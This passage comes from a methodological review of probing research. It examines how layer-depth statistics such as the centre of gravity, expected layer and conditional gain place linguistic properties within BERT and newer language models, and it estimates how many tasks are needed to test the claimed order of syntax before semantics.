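Suppose a model has four layers above layer 0, and a task's weights for layers 0 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The centre of gravity is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. A second task with a weight of 0.2 on every layer also has a centre of gravity of 2.0, although only the first task's weights peak at layer 2.

To tell such cases apart, Tenney and colleagues also measured how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

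*K* = Σₗ *s*ₗ log₂((*L* + 1) *s*ₗ)

*L* is the number of layers above layer 0. In the example, *K* is 0.2 bits for the first task and 0 for the second. A centre of gravity means little when *K* is close to 0, because uniform weights always put it in the middle of the model, at layer 6 for BERT-base and layer 12 for BERT-large.

The weights are also only indirect evidence of where information lies. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* points out that a probe tunes them only on its training data, so they do not show which layers matter for new text. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information, and a probe may be able to shift weight between them with little effect on its accuracy. However, the weights in that study of Dutch and multilingual BERT mostly formed smooth curves across the layers, although the probe had no information about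 the order of the layers. This would be unlikely if the weights were just noise.

### Cumulative probes and the expected layer

The second method measures performance directly. For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first could read only layer 0, the next a learned mix of layers 0 and 1, the next a mix of layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top. That makes 13 probes per task for BERT-base and 25 for BERT-large. The gain at layer *l* is the improvement in F1 score when the probe gets access to that layer:

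Δₗ = Scoreₗ − Scoreₗ₋₁

The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

*E* = Σₗ (*l* × Δₗ) / Σₗ Δₗ, with *l* running from 1 to *L*

The table works through two invented tasks in a model with four layers.

| Layer | Task A: score | Gain | Layer × gain | Task B: score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | | | 40 | | |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 86 | 6 | 12 | 50 | 6 | 12 |
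| 3 | 89 | 3 | 9 | 58 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 90 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | 20 | 35 | | 20 | 48 |

The expected layer is 35/20 = 1.75 for task A and 48/20 = 2.4 for task B. Both tasks score highest at layer 4, so ranking them by best layer would give a tie. Ranking them by expected layer puts A earlier, because more of its gain comes in the lower layers.

The formula leaves out what a probe can already read at layer 0. Task A scores 70 there, without any context, so its expected layer describes only the 20 points gained at later layers. For entities, context adds only 5.3 points in BERT-base, so the expected layer describes where those points came from, not where BERT holds most of its information about entities.

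When the total gain is small, a small improvement at a late layer can change the expected layer considerably. Suppose a task in BERT-large gains 6 points, all at layer 2, so its expected layer is 2. If half a point of that gain came at layer 24 instead, the expected layer would be (5.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 24)/6, or about 3.8. A different random start might change a score by half a point.

Gains can also be negative. Niu and colleagues found frequent and substantial drops in the pipeline study's scores, even though a probe that can read more layers has at least as much information as the one before it. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a new layer sometimes adds distracting features, which cause the probe to overfit (learn quirks of its training examples). Negative gains can make the formula give absurd results. With scores of 70, 80, 90, 90 and 86, the gains are 10, 10, 0 and −4. The expected layer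 is then 14/16, or about 0.9, which is below layer 1 even though half of the improvement came at layer 2.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) adapts the statistic to study how models build grammatical structures. It says the statistic was originally meant to show the broad progression of linguistic abilities, not the exact layers that build particular structures. Differences of a fraction of a layer between tasks should therefore be given little weight.

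### The order that Tenney and colleagues found

Tenney and colleagues report that parts of speech come first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Their abstract also places entities between parsing and semantic roles. They found the same general order in BERT-base and BERT-large.

In their re-analysis, Niu and colleagues found that the expected layer follows the classical sequence closely, while the centre of gravity follows it only weakly. In BERT-large, the learned weights also tend to favour much later layers than those where the scores improve most. A statement such as "coreference is at layer *n*" is therefore incomplete unless it names the statistic used.

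Proto-roles and semantic relations fit the sequence least well. Their learned layer weights were close to uniform, and their scores kept improving across nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues conclude that syntactic information is easier to localise than semantic information, which is spread through the network. They leave open whether BERT fails to form the right abstraction for these two tasks or whether the information they need is inherently hard to localise. The two tasks can still be ranked among the others by average layer, but that average does not identify particular layers where BERT handles them.

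Niu and colleagues report that the largest single gain falls within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them, a pattern the averages hide. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow cues, while harder examples may need many more layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann measured each layer's gain over the previous one in a 2022 study and also found by far the largest gains in the first layers. A task with a late expected layer may therefore differ from one with an early expected layer mainly in how many hard examples its dataset contains. The agreement results of Jawahar and colleagues show how strongly such a difference can affect a layer curve.

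The pipeline study shows the gains only as histograms without numerical labels, so readers cannot recalculate the expected layers or check how much each depends on a few late gains.

#### Applying the expected layer to the ten sentence tasks

Jawahar and colleagues see their results and the early edge-probing results on BERT as confirming each other. But the two suites have no task in common, and the best layer and the expected layer for the same task can be far apart. Jawahar and colleagues published their full table of scores, which can be used to estimate this gap.

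"What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?" includes no cumulative probes, but the best score up to each layer is a rough substitute, with the score for guessing used as layer 0. Tense then has an expected layer of 1.5, although its best layer is 9, because its score rises from 50 to 82.2 per cent at layer 1 and gains less than 8 points after that. Seven of the ten tasks fall between 1.0 and 1.8, including both surface tasks, two of the three syntactic ones and three of the five semantic ones. The other three are bigram shift at 4.2, coordination inversion at 4.9 and semantic odd man out at 5.1.

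These estimates attribute to layer 1 information that is already in the individual words' vectors at layer 0, because the start marker's vector can include it only from layer 1 onwards. Real cumulative probes would also give somewhat different numbers. Still, the gap between the three tasks with altered sentences and the other seven is far wider than the gap between syntax (average 2.5) and semantics (average 2.9).

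### Averages of other quantities

Later studies have applied the centre-of-gravity formula to other quantities, so the same name can refer to different statistics. For each task, *Probing via Prompting* selected the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most and averaged their layer numbers. Semantic roles, constituents and coreference all had lower averages than parts of speech, which contradicts the order in BERT. The contradiction could come from the different model or the different quantity.

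*Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of psycholinguistic features in language models, marks the best layer and a centre of mass for each feature. The centre of mass weights each layer by the probe's score there, not by a learned weight. Scores that are high at every layer pull this kind of average towards the middle of the model. In Jawahar and colleagues' table, sentence length, tense and semantic odd man out have their best scores at layers 3, 9 and 12, but their centres of mass are 6.2, 6.6 and 6.7. Subtracting the score for guessing can reduce the problem, as can using selectivity, which *Where meaning lives* also does.

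### Sentences that BERT resolved out of order

The order in the pipeline study is an average over many examples, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues also tracked how their cumulative probes' predictions for single sentences changed from layer to layer. One sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat badly" and "toronto" is a sports team. According to their conference poster, the semantic-role probes had identified "toronto" as the one acted on by layer 2 or 3. The entity probes first labelled it as a place and switched to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role was settled before the entity type, the reverse of the average order.

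In the other sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed to a proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed to an organisation in layers 4 to 5. From layers 6 to 9, the role probes began to label "china today" as the one doing the blacking out. These corrections follow the classical order, but a pipeline of separate programs would have passed the early mistakes on to later stages.

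Tenney and colleagues take these cases to mean that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information. The timing is compatible with that, but it does not show that the semantic role of "toronto" caused the change in its entity type. Both probes may have responded separately to "playoffs". Tenney and colleagues also write in the abstract that BERT "often" adjusts the order this way, but two selected sentences are not enough to show how often it happens.

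### The limits that Tenney and colleagues set

Tenney and colleagues call their study exploratory. They studied one encoder, BERT, to examine how a deep language model might organise information, and they ask for further work on whether the trends hold in general. BERT-large adds little evidence on this question because it shares BERT-base's design and training method.

They also recommend combining probes with tests of the model's behaviour, since probes alone do not show how the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) supports this caution. It erased properties from BERT's layers, measured the damage to the model's word predictions, and found a ranking of layers that partly differed from the pipeline account.

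## Testing the order with other statistics, languages and newer models

Since the two BERT studies of 2019, researchers have re-analysed the published scores, tried other depth statistics, and probed models of other languages and much larger models. Surface properties have usually come first in these tests, but whether syntax comes before semantics has depended far more on how they measured depth.

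### How closely the published scores follow the order

Niu and colleagues calculated how well the ten sentence tasks fit the claimed sequence from surface to syntax to semantics. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the tasks two at a time. A pair is concordant if the task from the lower level has the earlier best layer, and discordant if it has the later one. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, the correlation is:

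*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*₁ × *P*₂)

*P*₁ is the number of pairs whose levels differ, and *P*₂ is the number of pairs whose best layers differ. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the claimed order, and 0 means no association. The table sorts the 31 pairs whose levels differ, using the best layers that Jawahar and colleagues published.

| Pairs compared | Number | In the claimed order | Reversed | Same best layer |
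|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface and syntactic | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Surface and semantic | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Syntactic and semantic | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Over all ten tasks, the correlation is (24 − 3)/√(31 × 40), or 0.596. Sixteen of the 24 concordant pairs include a surface task (sentence length or word content). Without those two tasks, the correlation falls to (8 − 3)/√(15 × 23), or 0.269, so most of the apparent support for a three-step sequence comes from its first step.

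Because several tasks share a best layer, Niu and colleagues also tried giving each task its own layer, choosing the assignment that maximized the product of the ten accuracies. The correlation was then 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. Eight syntactic–semantic pairs were in the claimed order and seven were reversed. This second method is stricter than necessary, because two tasks in a pipeline can share a layer, but even the first method's correlation of 0.269 is weak.

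Reclassifying tense, subject number and object number as syntactic raises the correlation computed without surface tasks from 0.269 to 0.60, because ten of the twelve syntactic–semantic pairs are then in the claimed order and the other two are tied. However, this leaves only two semantic tasks.

Niu and colleagues used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely the depths of the eight edge-probing tasks follow a rising straight line along the classical sequence. The correlation was 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which averages layers by their learned weights, and 0.933 for the expected layer, which averages them by the gain in score. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could reach the opposite conclusion from a reader who saw only the other, even though both come from the same study, model and tasks.

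One weakness of the centre of gravity is that the learned weights depend on the scale of the vectors. If the vectors at layer 10 are twice as long as those at layer 5, a weight of 0.1 on layer 10 contributes as much to the mix as a weight of 0.2 on layer 5. Researchers can compare the weights as amounts of information only if they first bring all the layers to the same scale.

### Why an evenly spread task looks deep

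The expected layer has a different problem. Because it is an average, it assigns a location even to a task whose gains are spread over many layers. Niu and colleagues argue that the gains of the last three tasks in the sequence (coreference, proto-roles and relations) are spread over so many layers that these tasks have no location in BERT. They therefore do not accept even the correlation of 0.933 as support for the pipeline.

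The example of tasks A and B in a four-layer model, from the previous section, shows how this happens. Suppose a task C gains 5 points at every layer. Its expected layer is (5 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 5 × 4)/20 = 2.5. The table comparing the three tasks includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the gains from a uniform distribution, which is 0 when every layer contributes equally, and the layers by which each task reaches a quarter and three-quarters of its total gain.

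| Task | Gains at layers 1 to 4 | Expected layer | Divergence from uniform (bits) | Layer reaching 25% of gain | Layer reaching 75% of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4, 6, 8, 2 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Task C has the highest expected layer, so it would count as the deepest of the three, although no layer matters more to it than any other. It also makes a quarter of its gain by layer 1, earlier than task B does. Niu and colleagues say that the expected layer is a "layer torque". Torque is force multiplied by distance from a pivot, and the expected layer similarly multiplies each gain by its layer number, so one point gained at layer 24 of BERT-large adds as much to the sum as 12 points at layer 2.

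When gains are spread evenly across layers, the expected layer is always in the middle, at 12.5 in BERT-large. The largest gain fell within the first four layers for all eight tasks, so tasks with more evenly spread gains will tend to look deeper. The divergence from uniform falls along the classical sequence, with a correlation of −0.869, nearly as strong as the 0.933 for the expected layer. Divergence also falls as task difficulty rises, with a correlation of −0.879. It is therefore almost impossible to tell "later", "more evenly spread" and "harder" apart with these eight tasks.

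Niu and colleagues avoided averages by ranking the 24 layers of BERT-large by their gain on each task, then calculating Kendall's correlation between this ranking and the order of the layers. The coefficient is 1 if every layer gains less than the one below it, 0 if the gains show no trend, and −1 if they grow steadily with depth.

| Task, in the classical order | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
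| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

All eight coefficients are positive, so gains tend to shrink with depth on every task, slightly more consistently for coreference than for constituents. Coreference and relations would have negative coefficients if their gains came mostly from the upper layers. The coefficients do fall along the classical sequence (correlation −0.793), but they would also fall if gains became more evenly spread across layers along that sequence.

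Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence is inconclusive. They think it fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present side by side in all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. They don't claim to have shown that this alternative is true.

They also object that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal, giving an order but not distances. This objection seems weaker than the one about spread. Layer numbers count steps of computation, and an average number of steps is meaningful even if some steps change the vectors more than others. A researcher who reports an expected layer can address spread by also reporting the layers that reach 25 and 75 per cent of the gain, as in the table for tasks A, B and C. If one task reaches both points before another, the claim that it comes earlier is much safer.

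### A probe that weights tokens as well as layers

The pipeline study learned one set of layer weights per task and used it for every sentence. Niu and colleagues suspected that this hid differences between sentences, so they built a probe called GridLoc, which chooses its weights afresh for each sentence:

1. At each layer of BERT-base, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens and gives each token a weight.
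2. The probe uses these weights to combine the token vectors into one vector per layer.
3. It then gives each layer a weight and combines the layer vectors into a single vector.
4. A classifier predicts the label from that vector.

They ran GridLoc on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random seeds for the probe's starting weights and saved the results after each of 30 rounds of training. For each run, they took the layer with the highest average weight. The rank correlation with the claimed order was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks, close to the correlations from the published scores.

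Niu and colleagues consider this result more robust because it uses 600 data points per task (20 seeds × 30 rounds). This reduces the influence of any one training run, but the points come from the same dataset and the same BERT, and successive rounds of one run are closely related. The comparison of syntax and semantics still involves eight tasks.

The layer with the highest weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense, about 2 for bigram shift and 0.6 for tree depth. Six of the ten tasks had a standard deviation of more than one layer. On bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first seed produced a cluster of sentences for which layer 12 had the highest weight. In one run on the odd-man-out task, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth round of training. If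 two tasks differ by half a layer after a single run, their order could easily reverse in the next.

Token weights were much more stable. For nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually favoured the same token at every layer:

- Sentence length: the start marker.
- Word content: the listed word.
- Tense: the main verb, or its ending if BERT had split it off.
- Subject and object number: the relevant noun or its ending.
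- Top constituents: the first one or two words of the sentence.
- Bigram shift: the two swapped words.
- Odd man out: the replaced noun or verb.
- Coordination inversion: the conjunction between the clauses.

These tokens match what Mohebbi and colleagues found on four of the five tasks that they also examined. The exception is sentence length, which they had traced to the full stop and the end marker in the higher layers.

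Tree depth was the exception, with GridLoc favouring different kinds of word at different layers. Prepositions got most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues point out that all three belong to one step of the classical pipeline, part-of-speech tagging, yet here they are spread over four layers. They also see this as evidence that BERT encodes parts of speech, since the tree depth labels do not include them.

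That second inference is less secure. English has few prepositions, so the probe could learn to favour "of" and "at" as individual words. The recurrent network inside GridLoc also reads the whole sentence before it assigns weights, so it may find the main verb without relying on BERT to mark it. Niu and colleagues did not run a control task to rule this out.

### Gain over the previous layer in seven languages

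The ten sentence tasks and the eight edge-probing tasks differ from each other in many ways besides level. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the order with two matched pairs instead:

- Usual and unusual tags. "Book" is usually a noun, and a probe can learn this from the word alone. In "they book a table" it is a verb, which the probe can tell only from context. The expected order is usual tags first.
- Parents and grandparents. In "the old guards opened the gate", the grammatical head of "old" is "guards", one word to the right, and the head of "guards" is "opened", two words to the right of "old". The probe predicts the relative position of the head (the parent) or of the head's head (the grandparent). The expected order is parents first.

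They ran both pairs on seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a single language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. The training data for the probes came from 1,000 sentences per language. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, and each score was an average over ten random seeds.

#### Four ways to measure depth

Most studies place a property at the layer with the highest total score. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that this does not match the idea of a pipeline. An engineer would say that the tagger sits where it adds its tags, however long later programs go on passing them along. By analogy, a property belongs at the layer that gains most over the previous layer:

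gain(*l*) = Acc(*l*) − Acc(*l* − 1)

Acc(*l*) is the accuracy of a probe that reads layer *l*. This simple gain can miss new information if the layer loses something else at the same time. Suppose a probe scores 90 per cent on layer 3 and 90 per cent on layer 4, but 93 per cent when it receives both vectors joined end to end. Layer 4 has added something worth 3 points and dropped something of similar value, so the simple gain is 0. A conditional gain allows for this:

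conditional gain(*l*) = Acc([*l*; *l* − 1]) − Acc(*l* − 1)

Here [*l*; *l* − 1] stands for the two joined vectors. Kunz and Kuhlmann adapted this measure from conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021. The original version joins each layer to layer 0, so that it measures what the layer offers beyond the word by itself:

conditional score(*l*) = Acc([*l*; 0]) − Acc(0)

The table gives the best layer, averaged over the seven languages. The columns headed "Languages" show how many languages had the expected order, a tie or the reverse order.

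| Measure | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Languages | Parents | Grandparents | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7, 0, 0 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Conditional score | 7.3 | 7.6 | 3, 0, 4 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Gain over previous layer | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Conditional gain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0, 3, 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2, 3, 2 |

Usual tags came before unusual ones in all seven languages when ordered by total score, the most consistent result in the table. When ordered by gain over the previous layer, they came first in none of the languages, and the order was reversed in five. Both results can hold because a probe at layer 0, where there is no context, does poorly on words with unusual tags, so the first layer that supplies context raises the score sharply. Later layers add smaller improvements until the total score peaks around layer 6.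 Usual tags start with a high score and have little to gain at any layer.

Unusual tags can therefore emerge early in a model and still be most readable in its middle layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not think either measure is right in general, and they recommend reporting both. Anyone who claims that one property "becomes readable" before another has to specify which measure they mean. The largest gain is also a fragile statistic when all the gains are small, as in Czech and Turkish, where the conditional gains for tags never exceeded about 2 points.

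#### What the early layers contribute

The best layer ignores the size of the gains elsewhere, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculated each layer's share of the total conditional gain, counting negative gains as zero:

share(*l*) = max(0, *G*ₗ) / Σₖ max(0, *G*ₖ)

*G*ₗ is the conditional gain at layer *l*. On average, the early layers contributed a larger share of the gain for parents than for grandparents, as we would expect if parents come before grandparents.

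| Layers | Usual tags (%) | Unusual tags (%) | Parents (%) | Grandparents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| 1 to 3 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 67.1 | 61.5 |

The shares showed the parent–grandparent order in 15 of the 21 combinations of language and layer group, with one tie and five reversals. A coarser statistic, the best layer, had shown no difference between the two tasks. For tags, the shares agreed with the other gain measures in putting unusual tags first, although the difference almost disappeared by layer 3.

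About two-thirds or more of the gain on every task comes from the first three layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer from this that the features most useful to the probes are surprisingly shallow, even for grandparents. This pattern does not hold for every model. In Hebrew, layer 1 contributed nothing to the gain for parents or grandparents, and the first three layers together contributed only 27 per cent of the gain for parents.

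Neither pair had the same order in all seven languages on these shares. The models differ in training data and some training details as well as in language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann do not try to explain the differences in order by grammar. They also warn that information can skip a layer, since each layer adds to the vectors from the layer below, and that their shares do not account for information a model loses in higher layers.

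#### What joining layer 0 changes

Hewitt and colleagues found that the best layer is usually deeper by conditional score than by total score, and suggested that words with unusual tags were responsible. Kunz and Kuhlmann confirmed this difference but found no support for the explanation. The best layer shifted more for usual tags, from 3.6 to 7.3, than for unusual tags, from 6.1 to 7.6. In the English model, the best layer for usual tags shifted from 4 to 10.

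A plausible reason is that upper layers tend to lose information about which word they represent, and knowing the word is almost enough to predict its usual tag. Joining layer 0 to every layer restores that information, so upper layers no longer score lower for lacking it. If this explanation is right, part of the early peak for parts of speech in ordinary layer curves reflects the later loss of word identity. A researcher can easily check this by repeating the whole analysis with layer 0 joined to every layer.

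Conditioning on the previous layer changed a layer group's share by 5.6 points on average for tags and 3.9 for parents and grandparents. The tasks within a pair differed by much more, 16.9 points for tags and 11.1 for parents and grandparents. The simple gain is therefore probably good enough when time is short.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

Changing the model can move the peaks while leaving the order roughly intact. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* compared a Dutch BERT with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The comparison used the same Dutch data for both models and covered four tasks: part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, entity recognition and coreference. Both models have 12 layers and roughly followed the classical order.

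The largest layer weight was always at an earlier layer in multilingual BERT than in the Dutch model, so layer 7 does not play the same role in both, even though they have the same depth and read the same Dutch sentences. The paper suggests that multilingual BERT has to start turning its general representations back into specific words sooner because it has a large vocabulary and covers many languages, but it did not test this explanation.

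The study used two datasets from different genres of text for part-of-speech tagging and for dependency parsing. The weight curves were mostly the same on both, which suggests that they don't depend much on the choice of texts. But both datasets use equivalent annotation, so the comparison doesn't test whether the curves would change if the task were defined differently.

The study tests one property for each of four steps, so it can support a claim about the order of those four properties but not about the order of levels. Entity accuracy ranged only from 97.9 to 99.1 per cent across all layers of both models, so any position for entities in that order depends on a difference of about one point.

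#### Different layers within one task

The paper then broke part-of-speech tagging down by tag. It trained a probe on each of the 13 layers of both models, counting layer 0, and found that all 26 probes tagged 85 per cent of the test words correctly. These words can't help to locate parts of speech, since every layer handles them equally well. The remaining 1,720 words behaved in several ways:

- Closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, improved over about six layers and then mostly stayed level.
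- Nouns and proper nouns reached a high score quickly and changed little afterwards, though they declined somewhat in the Dutch model.
- Verbs went on improving for more layers than nouns did.
- Adjectives and adverbs declined in the later layers.

The errors changed too, with probes more often mistaking verbs for determiners in the first half of the layers and nouns for adjectives in the second half. The overall score can therefore stay steady while probes get worse on some words and better on others.

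This agrees with GridLoc's results for tree depth and with the comparison of usual and unusual tags. In each case, parts of speech differ by several layers, about as much as many of the gaps between tasks that researchers have interpreted as steps in a pipeline. A part-of-speech dataset with more verbs or more ambiguous words would probably peak later, which is another reason to report results by category as well as for the whole task.

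### Newer and larger models

Most tests of the order have used BERT or closely related models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covers a much wider range of 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B. Some predict masked words, as BERT does, but most predict the next word.

*Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 version of their paper, is the broadest test of the classical order so far, applying eight English tasks to 25 models. According to that version, early layers encode parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers encode entities and semantic roles, and later layers encode coreference and relations. The order held in BERT and in much newer models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

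In its conference version, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes a narrower claim. The abstract covers only lexical identity and inflection, not the order of the eight tasks. Researchers who cite the eight-task result should therefore name the October 2025 version. They should also check which depth statistic the result depends on for each task, because relations come last in the reported order, and in BERT their gains were spread so evenly across layers that an average layer exaggerated their depth.

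#### Word identity fades and inflection stays

The results on lexical identity and inflection come from English, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. For each word in a sentence, one probe predicted the lemma (the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and another predicted the inflection, such as past tense or plural.

With a linear probe, accuracy on the lemma was between 80 and 100 per cent in the first layers and then declined by widely varying amounts. It fell from about 90 to 30 per cent in DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, and from 95 to 25 per cent for Turkish, but ended at 60 to 80 per cent for Russian. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 90 and 100 per cent at every layer in most languages, and between 85 and 92 per cent in Turkish.

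Inflection can't be usefully placed in the layer order of these models because its curve is nearly flat, so the choice of best layer would depend on tiny differences. The tense and number tasks in the ten-task suite also had fairly flat curves in BERT, although they were harder because the probe had to identify the main verb, subject or object from a sentence vector.

Li and Subramani also ran control tasks with random labels. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection in most languages, but close to zero for lemmas. The latter is unsurprising, because a lemma is also a label that the probe has to memorise for each word. The declining curve is best understood as measuring how easily a probe can recognise the word.

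They are less clear about the kind of probe needed. The 2025 version says that a small neural network reads lemmas more accurately than a linear probe, but a later passage says the opposite for all model families. The claim that lemmas become "increasingly nonlinear" in later layers therefore needs caution, and the 2026 abstract does not repeat it.

#### Middle layers with one dominant direction

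Some newer models also differ from BERT in how their vectors are distributed. Li and Subramani counted the independent directions needed to account for 90 per cent of the variation among a layer's vectors. In BERT-base, the count for the middle layer was 451 out of 768. In Pythia-6.9B, it was 1,952 for the first layer and only one for the middle layer. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B also had extremely low counts in their middle layers, but Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 did not.

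Probes still predict inflection accurately from these middle layers, so the information is still there. But a statistic that mixes layers, such as the centre of gravity, could be misleading there, because a few very large values can dominate a weighted sum. Researchers who apply BERT-era statistics to newer models should at least rescale the layers and compare the result with probes on single layers.

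### What more models add when the tasks stay the same

The eight-task result on 25 models makes it unlikely that the order found in the pipeline study is an accident of BERT's training run, masked-word training or size. Researchers need such evidence from many models to support a claim like "parts of speech become readable before coreference in language models".

It is much weaker evidence about syntax and semantics in general. Every model receives the same sentences and labels, so any peculiarity of a dataset can shift the peak in all 25 models, and averaging over the models does not remove the shift.

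Models could also agree on the order because word identity fades with depth. In every model Li and Subramani tested, lemmas were harder to decode from deeper layers, so tasks that a probe can largely solve by memorising words, such as part-of-speech tagging, could peak early in all of them. A shortcut that works in one transformer is likely to work in most, so agreement across models cannot rule it out.

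The number of models can also overstate how varied they are. Of the 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, six are instruction-tuned versions of others on the list, and another six share one small design and differ only in the language of their training text. They are useful for testing the effect of instruction tuning or language, but they are not independent samples of language models.

Testing more models can still weaken a claim, as it did when Kunz and Kuhlmann compared seven BERT models. By total score, the best layer in English was 5 for parents and 6 for grandparents, so English alone would have supported the expected order. The two tied in three of the other languages, and the order was reversed in Swedish. Researchers should therefore test several models if they want to generalise about models, but new tasks are more useful for generalising about levels. Eight tasks on 25 models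 require 200 layer curves. The same number would cover 40 tasks on five models, with enough different syntactic and semantic properties to see whether the gap between the levels is larger than the differences within them.

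## Calculating how many tasks are enough

The number of tasks needed depends on how much tasks at the same level differ from each other and on how small a gap between levels the researcher wants to detect. The four calculations below apply textbook formulas to probing tasks. None comes from a probing study, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real task suite.

### Why tasks count as a sample

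All four calculations treat the tasks in a suite as a sample from a larger class, following Clark's 1973 argument about words. Clark objected that psychologists drew conclusions about words in general while treating words as a fixed effect, which researchers assume is constant across the population they want to describe, rather than as a random effect, which varies.

This mistake can make false positives much more common. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments to measure how often four statistical tests reported an effect that did not exist. In extreme cases, a test that accounted for variation only among participants, or only among words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

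In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. A test that treats eight tasks as fixed refers only to repetitions of the study with those tasks, so even if the test is correct, its result is much narrower than a claim about syntax and semantics, which also covers tasks outside the study.

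Researchers can't rely on intuition to decide which changes of task are harmless. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count words in a list, then replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra". In lists of ten words, this made no detectable difference (89.0 per cent correct against 91.2), but in lists of 20, accuracy fell from 48.2 to 29.6 per cent. Making "mango" more frequent lowered accuracy by 19 points in lists of ten but raised it by 7 points in lists of 30. Similarly, a probing researcher who swaps one coreference dataset for another can't safely assume that the depth will stay the same.

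### Chance agreement

Suppose a researcher predicts the exact order of *k* tasks and then finds it. If every order were equally likely, the probability of this would be 1/*k*!, where *k*! is the number of ways to arrange *k* tasks. For two levels with *m* and *n* tasks, the researcher predicts only that every task at one level comes before every task at the other. The probability of this perfect separation is:

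*m*! × *n*! / (*m* + *n*)!

| Prediction | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| Exact order of three tasks | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| Exact order of four tasks | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Two syntactic tasks before two semantic ones | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| Three before three | 1/20 (5.0%) |
| Three before five | 1/56 (1.8%) |
| One before seven | 1/8 (12.5%) |

A study of three tasks can therefore never reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if the results fit the prediction perfectly. An uneven suite is also inefficient, because a researcher with only one task at one level needs 19 at the other to match a suite with three at each.

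The same reasoning applies to imperfect results, such as the best layers that Jawahar and colleagues published for the ten sentence tasks. The two surface tasks came before the other eight, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. Three of the remaining eight tasks are syntactic, and there are 56 ways to choose three tasks from eight. If the tasks are ranked by best layer, with ties sharing a rank, 20 of these 56 choices put the chosen group at least as early as the real syntactic group. A result this favourable to the claimed order of syntax before semantics would therefore occur by chance about 36 per cent of the time.

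If tense and the two number tasks count as syntactic, no semantic task comes before a syntactic one. But 3 of the 28 ways to choose the two remaining semantic tasks give this result, so the probability of getting it by chance is still 11 per cent.

The numbers of tasks in the table are minimums. At best, they rule out chance, and the order could still come from a shortcut that affects one level more than the other. The probabilities also assume that the researcher fixed the prediction and the analysis in advance. Trying two classifications and two depth statistics, then reporting whichever combination gives a clean separation, could raise a 5 per cent probability to as much as 20 per cent.

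Imperfect separation is also weak evidence against a real order. Suppose semantic tasks peak two layers later than syntactic ones on average, and the peaks within each level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two layers. A study with three tasks per level would find perfect separation only about 26 per cent of the time. Even if the true gap were four layers, the study would find perfect separation only 62 per cent of the time.

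### Precision

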